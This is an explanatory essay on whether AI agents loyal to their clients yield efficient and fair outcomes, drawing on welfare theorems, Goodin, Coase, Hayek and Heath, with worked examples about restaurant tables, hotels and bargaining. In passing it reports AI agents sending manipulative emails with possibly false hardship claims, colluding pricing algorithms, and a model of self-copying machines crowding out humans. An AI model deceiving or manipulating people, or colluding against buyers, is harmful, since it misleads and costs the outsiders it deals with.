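# Invisible-hand arguments for loyal AI agents and the market failures that defeat them

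## Loyal agents, principals and how outcomes are judged

AI agents are programs that search, compare, book, buy and bargain for people and firms with little supervision. Suppose a thousand people each ask an agent to book a table for Saturday at the same restaurant, which has forty. Forty parties will eat there and 960 will not, however good the agents are. Every agent has done what its user wanted from it, but that doesn't settle whether the users, the restaurant and everyone else are better off for having such agents. One defence of the agents, borrowed from economics, is that if everybody has a capable representative working only for them, competition and bargaining turn all that one-sided effort into a good result for everyone. This is called an invisible-hand argument, after Adam Smith's phrase.

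The example exaggerates only a little. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, describes trying to book a San Francisco restaurant on the platform OpenTable at the minute the tables came up. A month of reservations went in about 90 seconds, and Barmann doubts that human fingers did all of it. In August 2026 Resy, another booking platform, banned an entrepreneur whose agent had been looking for a table at one New York restaurant "hundreds of times every hour", according to Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*

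### Loyalty, competence and honesty

An agent's principal, or client, is the person or firm it acts for. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of markets with AI agents by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, uses "principal" for anyone who deploys an agent. If a diner's software phones a restaurant and the restaurant's software answers, both the diner and the restaurant are principals.

A loyal agent pursues its principal's interests within the law and considers outsiders' interests only when doing so serves the principal. A loyal booking agent may be courteous to a restaurant and cancel early when plans change, because a good reputation there helps its client get a table next month. It will not give up a table just because someone else wanted it more.

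Loyalty concerns whose interests an agent serves, not how competently it serves them, and an agent can easily be loyal without being competent. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to want agents that are capable, knowledgeable about their preferences, and faithful; only faithfulness is loyalty. They use housing to show why knowing a person's preferences can be hard. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to tell an agent. A buyer may care about dozens of things at once, such as the commute, the schools and the light, so a perfectly faithful agent can still choose the wrong house. Loyal agents can also make simpler mistakes. In Barmann's article, Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, complains that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to error, such as a table for five booked for a party of two.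 A very competent agent can also be disloyal, for instance if the company that supplies it earns money by steering users toward certain sellers.

Better engineering should greatly reduce incompetence in agents, but it would not help the 960 people without a table on Saturday, whose agents may all have worked perfectly.

Honesty toward outsiders is separate from loyalty to the client. InternetUA's *У Британії ШІ-боти телефонують у ресторани та бронюють столики* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, describes a booking call to the British restaurant Bouchon Racine from a very human-sounding voice. The co-owner who answered grew suspicious and asked whether he was talking to a bot. The caller said it was an AI booking process, and he told it never to call again. The truthful answer presumably did the client no good. The co-owner of a Manhattan bistro described AI-written emails that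 play on the staff's sympathy, such as a request to move a table for six because someone is dying. Such an email is loyal to the client, but it is dishonest if nobody is dying.

A rule of honesty plays much the same role as the law in the definition of a loyal agent. It limits the means an agent may use for its client, but the agent still promotes only the client's interests. The rule may well exist because lies hurt outsiders, but then the people who wrote it weighed the outsiders' interests, and the agent merely follows it. So even if loyal agents are scrupulously truthful, the question of the forty tables remains.

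### Goodin's defence of special duties

A loyal agent counts only one party's interests, which appears to conflict with impartial moral theories that count everyone's equally. Lawyers, parents and governments faced this objection long before software did. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, answers it for governments, and the answer carries over to other representatives. Philosophers distinguish general duties, which everyone owes to everyone, from special duties, which people owe to particular others such as their children, clients or fellow citizens. Goodin holds that special duties are at bottom "distributed general duties", meaning duties we all owe to one another that have been assigned to particular people. He calls this the assigned-responsibility model. His main illustration is a swimmer drowning off a crowded beach. If hundreds of onlookers all plunge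 in, they get in one another's way and several people may drown. If the beach has a lifeguard, the duty of rescue falls on the lifeguard, only because of the appointment. Similarly, hospital patients do better when each has a particular doctor than when every doctor divides the day equally among all the patients. Dividing the work lets people specialise and spares them from having to know many cases in detail. Some procedures, such as a trial with opposing lawyers, also presuppose that each side has its own advocate.

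Since special duties on this account draw all their moral force from general ones, the general ones can override them, at least at the margin. Goodin also argues that representatives may press the claims of their own people on the presumption that everybody has a representative, and that "then, and only then" does a system of universal special pleading work. Following the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom, he says attorneys may fight for their clients as hard as they can if and only if everyone has legal representation. When somebody has no representative, the duty to that person returns to the whole group. If a clerical error leaves a patient off every doctor's list, all the doctors in the hospital are responsible for that patient. Representatives also need the means to do their work. If some states have many people to look after and few resources, Goodin's model calls for moving resources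 or responsibilities until each state can meet its responsibilities.

This argument is appealing for AI agents because an agent that knows one client's tastes and budget will serve that client better than a public-spirited program trying to please a whole city, and if everybody has an agent, everybody's interests are represented. But that condition is hard to meet. Some diners have no agent, and others have a weak one. Jackson remarks that searching for tables as hard as the banned entrepreneur did would probably take a premium subscription. By Goodin's own test, it is then doubtful whether people with strong agents may use their advantage to the full.

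Now suppose the condition holds, and all thousand diners have equally good agents. Goodin is persuasive that this condition is necessary for a good outcome, but he seems too quick to treat it as sufficient. Doctors who each look after their own patients do not usually undo one another's work, though they may when beds run short. A thousand agents competing to book forty tables mostly undo one another's work. Whether universal advocacy turns out well depends on how the advocates affect one another, and giving everyone an advocate does not settle that.

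So a defence of this kind depends on facts about outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* gives the example of someone who believes that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and who can give x units of good to a friend or x+1 units to a stranger. That person ought to help the stranger unless doing so would cause further damage, to the friendship or to friendship as an institution. The friend's claim is only derivative, and it lapses whenever helping someone else would have better consequences. The exception for further damage matters a lot for AI agents. People would stop confiding in an agent that dropped them whenever a stranger stood to gain slightly more, and the comparison must include the benefits they would then lose.

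One can defend loyalty without appealing to outcomes. The user paid for the service, the provider promised it, and people ought to keep their promises. That may well explain what the provider owes the user, but it gives an outsider much less reason to accept that loyalty. The 961st diner was not party to the promise and can reasonably ask why other people's contracts should leave them worse off. An argument that the whole scheme works out well, including for outsiders, would be a reply to that diner.

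It also matters whether we are judging a single act or the whole arrangement. Goodin thinks that a lifeguard in the middle of a rescue should carry on with it, and that the community should consider elsewhere whether the beach has the right lifeguard, or the right arrangement altogether. A single harmful act by a loyal agent therefore does not refute the argument for loyal agents, though harm that regularly follows from the arrangement would count heavily against it.

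### Two measures of a good outcome

Economists mostly use two standards to judge how well a scheme works. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Total surplus is the monetary value of what all parties gain from their dealings, minus all costs.

A restaurant has one available table, and two people want it. Ana would pay up to $200 for the reservation, on top of the price of the meal, and Ben would pay up to $60. The restaurant earns the same from either and forbids resale. Leaving the table empty is inefficient by both the Pareto and total surplus measures, since seating either person would help them without hurting anyone. Giving the table to Ben is Pareto efficient, because the only way to help Ana is then to take it from him. Giving it to Ana would be Pareto efficient for the same reason. But total surplus is $60 if Ben has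 the table and $200 if Ana does, so by that measure moving it from Ben to Ana is an improvement of $140, even though Ben gets nothing in return.

If the restaurant allowed resale, the two measures would agree. Ben could sell the reservation to Ana for $100. He would be $40 better off than if he had eaten there, and she would be $100 better off, since the table is worth $200 to her. Once that trade is possible, it is no longer Pareto efficient for Ben to keep the table. Pareto efficiency depends on what people are able to do, so a change in the rules can make an efficient outcome inefficient even if the outcome itself stays the same.

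An outcome with the highest possible total surplus is always Pareto efficient, because if someone could still be made better off without making anyone worse off, the total could rise. But a Pareto-efficient outcome need not have the highest total surplus, as Ben's dinner shows. Pareto efficiency is a weak standard, and it is the one used in the first welfare theorem, the result about competitive markets that gives invisible-hand arguments much of their force.

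Both measures ignore whether benefits are distributed fairly, so neither is the same as overall good. If Ana got the table every Saturday for a year and Ben never did, each Saturday's outcome would still be Pareto efficient, and total surplus would still be at its highest. Shahidi and colleagues likewise point out that efficiency gains in markets with AI agents do not determine who receives them.

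Surplus is also biased because it weights people by what they can pay. Ana's $200 and Ben's $60 are the amounts each would pay. If Ana earns five times as much as Ben, his $60 may well reflect the stronger wish, and the wishes of someone with no money to spare hardly count. Economists sometimes reply that a larger total would allow the winners to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. That is true, but unless Ana actually pays Ben, he loses the dinner and gets nothing in return.

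This gap matters for anyone who uses Goodin to argue for loyal agents. He rejects the view of a country as a club for mutual benefit, partly because such a club would have no reason to keep members who cost more than they contribute, such as people with severe disabilities from birth. On his model, the state is still responsible for them. He judges the whole scheme by how well it meets our duties to everyone, and a scheme could raise total surplus every year without meeting our duties to people who have little to spend.

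The two measures are still useful, particularly for identifying bad arrangements. If an arrangement leaves everybody worse off than some available alternative, we can call it bad without first settling what fairness requires.

### How loyal agents can leave both clients worse off

That can happen even when every agent serves its client as well as possible. Suppose Ana and Ben each value the table at $100, and each can choose either a free basic booking agent or a premium one that costs $30 for the evening and is always faster. If their agents are equally fast, each has a 50% chance of getting the table. The figures below are average gains in dollars.

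| | Ben uses basic | Ben uses premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana uses basic** | Ana 50, Ben 50 | Ana 0, Ben 70 |
| **Ana uses premium** | Ana 70, Ben 0 | Ana 20, Ben 20 |

If Ben uses the basic agent, Ana raises her gain from $50 to $70 by choosing the premium one. If Ben uses the premium agent, the same choice raises her gain from nothing to $20. So she should pay for the premium agent whatever Ben does, and since the table is symmetrical, so should he. They end up in the bottom right corner with $20 each, when they could have had $50 each if both had used the basic agent.

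That corner is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient, and it has the lowest total surplus, $40 against a possible $100. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, but both would do better if both kept quiet than if both informed.

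In a Nash equilibrium, each party is doing the best it can given what the others do, so no one has a reason to change course alone. Such an equilibrium can be very good, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road, but judging whether it is good requires looking at the payoffs. Shahidi and colleagues warn that adopting AI agents may be individually rational for every consumer and firm, yet the resulting equilibrium may be poor, particularly where agents impose costs on one another, serve their principals imperfectly, or deal with parties who know different things. The first of these problems is enough to produce a poor outcome for Ana and Ben. Their agents are faithful, and neither client is hiding anything.

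The two of them can avoid this outcome by making an enforceable promise to stick to the basic agent. Each would gain $30, and a loyal agent would advise its client to sign. A thousand diners who have never met have no practical way to make such a promise.

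## The argument that universal loyalty serves everyone

A defender of loyal agents can accept what happened to Ana and Ben but consider it unusual. People mostly ask agents to buy, sell and agree terms, and the pursuit of private advantage has a much better record in those tasks than in a race for one table. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) looks forward to AI agents that act as "our faithful representatives" and very cheaply find partners, negotiate and check that agreements hold. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, goes further in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He wants everyone to have a "tireless, personal advocate" that works for its user within the law and the provider's terms of service.

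Neither of them sets the argument out in steps, but it has to run roughly like this:

1. An agent serves one client better than it could serve everybody at once.
2. Under certain conditions, if all parties pursue their own aims, the outcome is efficient.
3. An efficient outcome is good by an impartial standard, provided that people started from a fair position.
4. Those conditions hold closely enough where AI agents work.

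It follows that someone who cares equally about everyone should want each agent to be loyal to its own client. Goodin's remarks about doctors and lifeguards support the claim about serving one client, which seems fairly safe. A theorem supports the claim about efficiency, but most of the argument's problems come from the claim that the theorem's conditions hold.

### The first welfare theorem

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which people buy and sell as much as they like and the amount they want of each good equals the amount there is. By the first welfare theorem, any such equilibrium is Pareto efficient if four conditions hold:

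- **Complete markets.** Everything people care about has a price at which they can trade it.
- **Price-taking.** Each buyer and seller treats prices as fixed.
- **No unpriced effects.** What one person does affects others only through prices.
- **Adequate information.** People know what they are buying and selling.

The argument also relies on a technical assumption, local non-satiation, which means there is always some small change to a person's basket of goods that would make them happier.

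Quint (2014), in *Some Beautiful Theorems with Beautiful Proofs*, proves the theorem for an economy with firms. Without firms, the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose Ana owns ten loaves, Ben owns ten cheeses, and each item is priced at $5. They are the only two people in the market, but both take the prices as given. Each has $50 to spend, and they trade until both have the best basket they can afford. Now suppose some other division of the twenty items would make Ana better off and Ben no worse off. Ana's new basket would have to cost more than $50, since otherwise she would have bought it. Ben's would have to cost at least $50. If it cost $48, he could have bought it, spent the other $2 on a little more of something he likes, and been better off than he is now, but he already has the best basket he can afford. The two new baskets would therefore cost more than $100 together. But they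 hold the same ten loaves and ten cheeses, which are worth $100, so no such division exists.

The general proof works the same way. Let person i start with goods eᵢ and choose the best affordable basket xᵢ at prices p. Suppose another allocation yᵢ makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Then p·yᵢ ≥ p·eᵢ for everyone, with a strict inequality for whoever is better off. Summing over everyone gives p·Σyᵢ > p·Σeᵢ. But the new allocation only redistributes the existing goods, so Σyᵢ = Σeᵢ and the two sides are equal, which is a contradiction.

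The proof uses every condition. Ana "would have bought" a better basket only if a market for it existed, she could buy it at the going price, and she knew what was in it. The proof also assumes that Ana cares only about her own basket. If Ben's basket contains a drum kit and they share a wall, taking away the drums could make Ana much better off without raising the cost of her own basket.

The proof doesn't require anyone to be kind, which is why the theorem appeals to defenders of loyal agents. But Quint points out that even when its conditions hold, the theorem covers only what happens if people reach an equilibrium. It doesn't show that they will reach one, and sometimes none exists. In one of his examples, two people each own one unit of each of two goods. The first wants the goods only in equal amounts and refuses to trade, while the second cares only about whichever good he has more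 of and always wants to swap one for the other. No prices can satisfy both, so there is no equilibrium.

### From price-takers to advocates

An agent that buys groceries at posted prices fits the theorem well. The theorem assumes that people choose the best basket they can afford, and the agent does this for its client, probably more reliably than a tired shopper would. But people also want agents that haggle, and an agent that tries to change the price violates price-taking, which Quint calls "the key assumption".

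This objection is weaker than it first appears, because whether traders have to accept the market price depends less on what they want than on how many of them there are. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, compares a market of one buyer and one seller with a larger one. With only two parties, either can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and any price that leaves both better off can be an equilibrium if the other side believes the offer is final. So both sides posture, and some worthwhile sales never happen. If there is a second seller and both sellers charge too much, each is left with unsold stock and can sell all of it by charging slightly less than the other. A very aggressive agent facing 500 competing sellers of the same kettle will therefore end up paying about the market price. The same agent negotiating a salary, a house sale or the settlement of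 a dispute has only one counterparty, or a few, so the theorem does not apply.

In those one-on-one cases, better agents could even make things worse. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) recall an old insight that it helps to bargain through someone less desperate for a deal than you are. You can arrange this only to a limited extent with a human representative, but an AI agent's preferences are much easier to choose. They warn of a "race to the bottom" in which clients choose ever tougher agents and deals collapse.

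Suppose a seller would take anything above $60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay anything up to $100. Each can send a flexible agent or a stubborn one, and both kinds are perfectly loyal. Two flexible agents settle on $80, and each client gains $20. If one agent is stubborn and the other flexible, the stubborn agent's client gains $30 and the other client $10. Two stubborn agents never agree, so the clients gain nothing. In the equilibrium where both clients use the same strategy, each picks a stubborn agent half the time. A quarter of the sales then fall through, and each client gains $15 on average, instead of the $20 they would each gain with two flexible agents.

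More sellers do not always help either. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level in repeated pricing games, and similar evidence from German petrol stations after 2017. Some researchers think the algorithms explore too little and settle early into not undercutting each other. If so, forcing them to try more prices should help, but a seller's loyal agent would have no reason to support that.

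Advocates also persuade, whereas the theorem takes people's preferences as given. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the theorem for economies with advanced AI and says its new conditions must cover manipulation, among other things, because satisfying a desire somebody has planted in you is worth less than satisfying your own. Perrier also defines an agent's divergence as the difference between what the agent pursues and what is good for its principal. Perfect loyalty and perfect knowledge of the principal would reduce that difference to zero, but they would not prevent manipulation by the other side's agent or stop anyone from moving prices.

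### Knowledge that only the client has

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, also supports the claim about efficiency, with an argument for leaving decisions to separate parties that does not require perfect markets. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular times and places, such as that a machine is idle or a ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics leave such facts out, so a central planner never learns them, and Hayek concludes that the decision has to stay with the "man on the spot". He knows little about the rest of the world, but prices make up for much of what he doesn't know. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economise, even though few of them know why.

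A loyal agent is well placed to know details about its user that a planner is unlikely ever to find out. In one of Krier's examples, the agent knows that its user would happily share a car to work, but only if this added less than ten minutes to the trip.

But Hayek's account has two parts, local knowledge and prices, and agents supply only the first. When a thousand agents compete for forty free reservations, their requests don't show who wants a table most. Lynne Kiesling, on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, reports a simulation by Imas and Krishnan in which AI agents did not develop prices on their own. When everyone used an agent, congestion cut welfare by 88%, and most of the gains returned once the researchers introduced a price mechanism. The percentages depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions, but the direction of the result is what one would expect from Hayek's argument.

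AI may also weaken Hayek's case against central procedures. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to work out people's preferences from ordinary conversation, which would make it practical to run matching procedures that need each person's ranking of thousands of jobs or homes. These procedures could then use knowledge that Hayek thought would never reach the centre. Kiesling doubts that AI can remove the problem, since people often discover what they want only when they see a result and object to it. This is surely true of choosing a house, but less obviously true of booking a restaurant table. It is also as much a problem for a loyal agent as for a planner.

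### Bargaining that costs almost nothing

The economist Ronald Coase suggested that when markets leave an effect unpriced, the people involved could bargain over it. Lü (2025) notes in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* that Coase never exactly stated the theorem named after him. On the usual reading, rational people will reach an efficient arrangement by themselves if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing.

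Suppose a bar can earn an extra $300 a night from a live band, which costs the woman next door $200 worth of sleep. If she has a right to quiet, the bar can pay her $250, and both gain $50. If the bar has a right to make noise, she would pay at most $200 to stop the band, which is less than the $300 the bar would give up. The band plays in either case, which gives the higher total surplus. But if she has the right to quiet and the deal takes $150 of lawyers' time, nobody makes the deal, because the lawyers cost more than the $100 it would create.

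Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to cut these transaction costs. Finding a partner, learning prices, negotiating, writing a contract and checking that the other side keeps it are mostly clerical and mental work, which agents can do cheaply. An agent's time is also cheap enough for it to start negotiating a summer rental a year and a half ahead. Krier applies the idea to pollution and noise. He imagines a delivery lorry whose agent sees a price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and either pays the residents or takes another route. Agents could also let ten thousand people living near a factory form a bargaining coalition almost instantly. If this worked, it would repair the theorem's weakest point, because people would pay for harm they now cause for free.

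Easy bargaining is not enough, however, when people can gain by bluffing. Krier discusses a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood. He proposes that the homeowners form a club in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single offer. He argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, since all receive the same price and a figure that is too high may kill the deal. That is true for a homeowner whose figure does not set the price. But if everyone must agree and is paid the same amount, the highest figure sets the price, so whoever enters it may gain by exaggerating.

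Suppose ten homeowners would each lose $5,000 and the building is worth $80,000 to the developer. If they all report honestly, each receives $5,000. If one of them enters $7,000, they all receive $7,000, the developer still builds, and the bluffer is $2,000 better off. But she could not know the building's value, and if it had been only $60,000, her bluff would have stopped a project whose benefits exceeded its harms by $10,000. The problem is a general one. Quint's notes include a theorem that when a buyer and a seller each have private information about how much they value a thing, no procedure can capture all the possible gains from trade. Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim, which would make bluffing expensive. That would probably help, but a homeowner who plans to hold out is unlikely to volunteer for the tax, so somebody has to impose it.

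A further difficulty in large groups is that each member may do better by staying out of an agreement while the others join. Krier could reply to the story of the thousand diners that agents give them a practical way to promise one another to use only basic agents. Suppose each values a table at $100. Under the pact, each diner has a 4% chance of a table, worth $4. A diner who stays out, pays $30 for a premium agent and beats everybody else gains $70. Each diner therefore wants the other 999 to sign. If the pact took effect only once all thousand had signed, each would have a veto and could demand payment for signing. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a similar point about firms that automate too much, because each firm's automation reduces demand for the others' products. Even with free negotiation, every firm does better by automating, whatever the rest do, so the obstacle is "incentive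 compatibility, not transaction costs".

AI agents might have ways around this that people lack. Hadfield and Koh describe work on agents that can read each other's source code. Each can cooperate on the condition that the other's code commits it to do the same, which can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. This would have saved Ana and Ben $30 each, but it is harder to see it working among a thousand strangers whose agents come from companies that keep their code secret. Agents could also use ordinary contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested self-interested agents built on language models in a bargaining task where cooperation could benefit all of them. The agents performed poorly in asymmetric settings, and most real negotiations are asymmetric. Better models may well improve on that, but they would also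 be better at bluffing.

### The fair starting point

The bar's neighbour does much better if she starts with the right to quiet. The band plays either way, but she is paid $250 for the lost sleep only if she has that right. Krier accepts this and calls the choice of starting rights a constitutional one, which he would leave to existing law and democratic politics. He also concedes that a poor farmer may accept a low price for the right to pollute his land because he needs cash now.

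The second welfare theorem is economists' standard reply to worries about fairness. It says that, under further assumptions, any Pareto-efficient allocation is a competitive equilibrium for some starting distribution of goods. Quint gives the assumptions, which are roughly that people prefer mixtures to extremes and that production has no economies of scale. A society could therefore redistribute first and leave the rest to competition, so fairness and efficiency are compatible in principle. But loyal agents will start from the existing distribution, and the theorem does not show that an efficient outcome is good if nobody has redistributed first.

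The starting point also includes the agents themselves. Krier expects good ones to become so cheap that inequality hardly matters, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and he proposes public vouchers until then. Shahidi and colleagues are less sure, because although copying software costs almost nothing, an agent's price could rise with the stakes if it performs better with more computing power. They expect the gains from extra computing power to shrink eventually. In a contest, however, even a small edge can decide who gets the whole prize, so unequal access could still matter.

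### Heath's designed competitions

Heath's defence of rivalry fits advocates better than the welfare theorem does. If all the runners in a race train for three hours a day, the most talented probably still wins, and the runners as a group gain nothing from the time they spent. Each trains anyway, because a runner who didn't would lose. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the competitors, and society sets it up deliberately because spectators enjoy the result. Heath considers a competition healthy if its benefits to outsiders outweigh the losses to the competitors. Training usually meets this standard, but steroid use, which forces every rival to do the same, does not.

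Price competition has the same structure. Sellers would all prefer to keep prices high, but buyers gain when sellers undercut one another, and everyone else can tell from the resulting prices how scarce goods are. Antitrust law even forbids sellers from agreeing to stop undercutting one another. Other rules ban tactics that help no one outside the competition. In 1994 Hungarian officials had to clear paprika from the shops because manufacturers had been grinding old paint, much of it containing lead, into the spice to improve its colour, and honest producers had to compete with the adulterated product. Heath attributes the difference between good and bad competition to the rules, since the competitors in both simply want to win.

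Two shopping agents that play fifty kettle sellers off against one another pass his test easily. Ana and Ben's premium agents fail it because they cost $60 between them, the restaurant fills its table either way, and no outsider gains. The test needs one refinement, because a competition can be healthy as a whole and still waste effort at the margin. For example, spectators may get nearly as good a race when the competitors train three hours a day as when they train five. So one should also ask whether a bit more effort helps outsiders more than it burdens the competitors.

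Heath does not think that a healthy competition excuses every tactic used in it. He follows the philosopher Arthur Applbaum in holding that competitive tactics harm rivals, and that the wider benefits outweigh this harm only for particular tactics. A used-car buyer may expect the dealer to lie without having agreed to it. Heath also quotes Kenneth Arrow, who proved a version of the welfare theorem with Gerard Debreu. Arrow wrote that when the theorem's conditions fail, it is "wrong to obfuscate the issue" by invoking efficiency. Heath derives from this a duty not to profit from market failures. A review of his collected essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that efficiency is not a value-free standard, because calling anyone better or worse off already assumes some view of what is good for people.

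This version of the argument is much less general. The welfare theorem, where it applies, covers every market at once, whereas Heath's test has to be applied to each competition separately, with evidence about who gains and who loses.

### How close real markets come

Shahidi and colleagues give good reasons to think that agents will bring many markets closer to the theorem's conditions. Some firms profit when customers choose badly, for instance by signing phone contracts that don't suit their usage, and an agent that calculates the costs would prevent much of this. Agents also make searching take very little time or effort. As they direct spending toward better products, producers get clearer evidence of what people want. Hadfield and Koh likewise think that lower frictions push the economy "toward the Arrow-Debreu world", the idealised economy the theorem describes.

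Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers because it, like AI agents, made searching easier, but Shahidi and colleagues note that this mostly did not happen. When products differ, easier searching can even raise prices, and firms may respond to capable agents by making their prices harder to compare. When applying for jobs takes little effort, employers can receive more applications than they can handle. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question, which seems right.

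Agents that misjudge their clients cause a less obvious problem. Hadfield and Koh show that these mistakes don't harm the price system when the market is large and the errors are independent and average out to zero. If a thousand agents each misjudge their client's taste in coffee at random, total demand for each brand barely changes. If they all run on the same model and it slightly overrates one brand, that brand's price rises and growers respond to the extra demand, although nobody likes the coffee any better. Since a few companies supply most of the leading models, independence is a strong assumption. Some distortions do help buyers, as in a model Hadfield and Koh cite where agents' skewed choices lower prices enough to outweigh the mistakes.

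In a much more extreme model, by Ely and Szentes, machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines tend to copy themselves too fast, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from the rest. The fast copiers take over, and human consumption falls to zero in every stable equilibrium. The model shows how badly a price system can do when buyers cannot tell what they are buying, though it should not be read as a forecast.

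Platforms may also keep competition from working. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors and may program to favour its own offers. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on their chapter, Rothschild expects users to end up with their own agents, but warns that platforms could keep their power by restricting how agents communicate with one another. He thinks an open market would spread the benefits more fairly. A loyal agent is of limited use to a client if the best seller's website blocks it.

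Rothschild also argues that AI agents should be compared with the people and systems they would replace, rather than with an all-knowing ideal, as they often are. An agent that picks a mediocre washing machine may still do better than a buyer who gave up after ten minutes. This gives defenders a fair reply to anyone who rejects agents because markets are imperfect. But the welfare theorem concerns the ideal market, so defenders who argue that agents improve on the present need evidence that they do.

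The evidence is likely to differ between markets, depending on which condition fails. Unlike in the cases below, no condition fails when one more buyer makes kettles slightly more expensive for the others, because the effect works through the price.

| Where loyal agents do harm | The condition that fails |
|---|---|
| Rivals spend effort on a prize of fixed size | No unpriced effects: each one's effort lowers the others' chances, and nobody pays for that |
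| Agents crowd a website or booking line | No unpriced effects: each user slows down the rest for free |
| Agents send out messages in bulk | Complete markets: the sender does not have to buy the reader's attention |
| Polished applications no longer show who is good | Adequate information: employers cannot tell the applicants apart |
| Insurance customers know their own risks better than the insurer | Adequate information: one price has to cover very different costs |
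| Sellers' agents exploit buyers' mistakes | Adequate information, and often price-taking, since a seller may set a separate price for each buyer |
| Schools and restaurants hand out places by rule | Complete markets: people cannot buy or sell the places |

Several of these failures can occur in the same market. Heath warns that once one condition fails anywhere in the economy, there is no general reason to expect that meeting the others more closely will make the outcome more efficient.

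## Which harms to third parties count: price effects and unpriced costs

Buying a kettle makes kettles very slightly more expensive for everybody else, and playing the drums at night keeps the neighbours awake. Both leave third parties worse off without their consent, but only the drumming is a problem for the welfare theorem. Economists call both effects externalities. *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?* (Endörfer, 2021) gives a formal definition that covers both, under which an externality exists whenever one person's welfare changes with something another person controls.

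*Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) separates price effects from unpriced costs by writing a household's utility as u(x, z). Here x is the list of goods the household consumes, and z is everything else that affects it, such as pollution or the average quality of goods on sale. The household chooses x and takes prices and z as given. A pecuniary externality affects outsiders only by changing prices. A technological externality changes z, so it affects outsiders without passing through prices. The same distinction applies to firms, with profit in place of utility. Despite its name, a technological externality need not involve technology, and a long queue is one example.

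### Ten dearer rooms and four empty ones

Suppose a conference comes to a small town, and the delegates' agents book so many hotel rooms that the price rises from $100 to $120. Ten other guests each pay $20 more, so they lose $200 in total and the hotels gain $200. An eleventh traveller, who would have paid up to $110, stays at home and loses the $10 she would have gained at the old price. But her room goes to a delegate who values it at $120 or more, so total surplus rises by at least $10.

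Greenwald and Stiglitz give two reasons why price effects generally "net out" in the standard model. First, buyers lose the price rise times the quantity they buy, sellers gain the price rise times the quantity they sell, and in equilibrium those quantities are equal. Second, anyone who changes plans because of a very small price rise was nearly indifferent to begin with, so they lose almost nothing.

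Now suppose one delegate doesn't yet know where his meetings will be. His agent holds five refundable rooms and cancels four of them at nine in the evening, too late for the hotels to rebook them. Four other travellers, who valued a room at $150 each, had found the town full and stayed at home. Each of them loses $30, and each empty room costs its hotel $120, so the total loss is $600, none of which went to anyone else. The client gained a wider choice, worth perhaps $40 to him.

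The price rise doesn't affect the proof of the welfare theorem, because everyone still ends up with the best basket they can afford at the resulting prices. The held rooms do undermine it, because holding them was free and the agent therefore had no reason to consider the travellers at home. Those travellers would have been better off if the agent had released the rooms at noon, which would have cost its client at most $40. Perrier notes that taxes, liability or regulation can restore the link between an agent's choices and their cost to others, and that the theorem's conclusion does not follow until they do. Here a cancellation fee of $120 a room would be enough, since no loyal agent would then hold four spare rooms for a benefit of $40. Whether an effect on outsiders is left out of prices therefore depends on the hotel's terms as well as on what the agent does.

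### Five common complaints

A useful test is whether anyone else received what the third party lost. The traveller who pays $120 loses $20 to a hotel, so her loss is a pecuniary externality.

A seller who is bargained down is a party to the sale, not a third party. If a buyer's agent gets a bicycle for $70 when two gentler agents would have settled on $80, the buyer gains the $10 that the seller loses. Other bicycle sellers may then have to accept less too, which is a pecuniary externality for them. But if an agent bargains so hard that the sale falls through, nobody gets the gain from that sale.

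When agents that will never buy anything fill a supplier's inbox with queries, the supplier loses an hour reading them. This is a technological externality because the lost hour isn't transferred to anyone else.

The held booking also imposes an unpriced cost, although it's less clear that the hotel is a victim. It offered free cancellation, probably because guests like it, and it could have charged a fee or overbooked. The travellers who found the town full are clearer victims because they had no say in those terms.

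The rival who loses a job to another applicant is the hardest case to classify. If the other applicant's agent offered to work for less, the loss came through a price. But often the employer has fixed the salary in advance, so no price moves, though the job still goes to someone. Wilkinson (2022), in *Market Harms and Market Benefits*, would count this as a market effect, since his definition includes changes in the goods available to other people as well as in prices. A driver who empties a petrol station's tanks has the same kind of effect on the next customer. Greenwald and Stiglitz put the time people spend searching for work among the z variables, because it depends on how many others are searching. Both descriptions fit, since someone else receives the salary but nobody gains from the rival's extra months of searching. *Value, Externalities, and the Boundaries of the Market* (2020)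 argues that some pecuniary externalities are conceptually indistinguishable from technological ones and can be inefficient, which seems right for cases like this.

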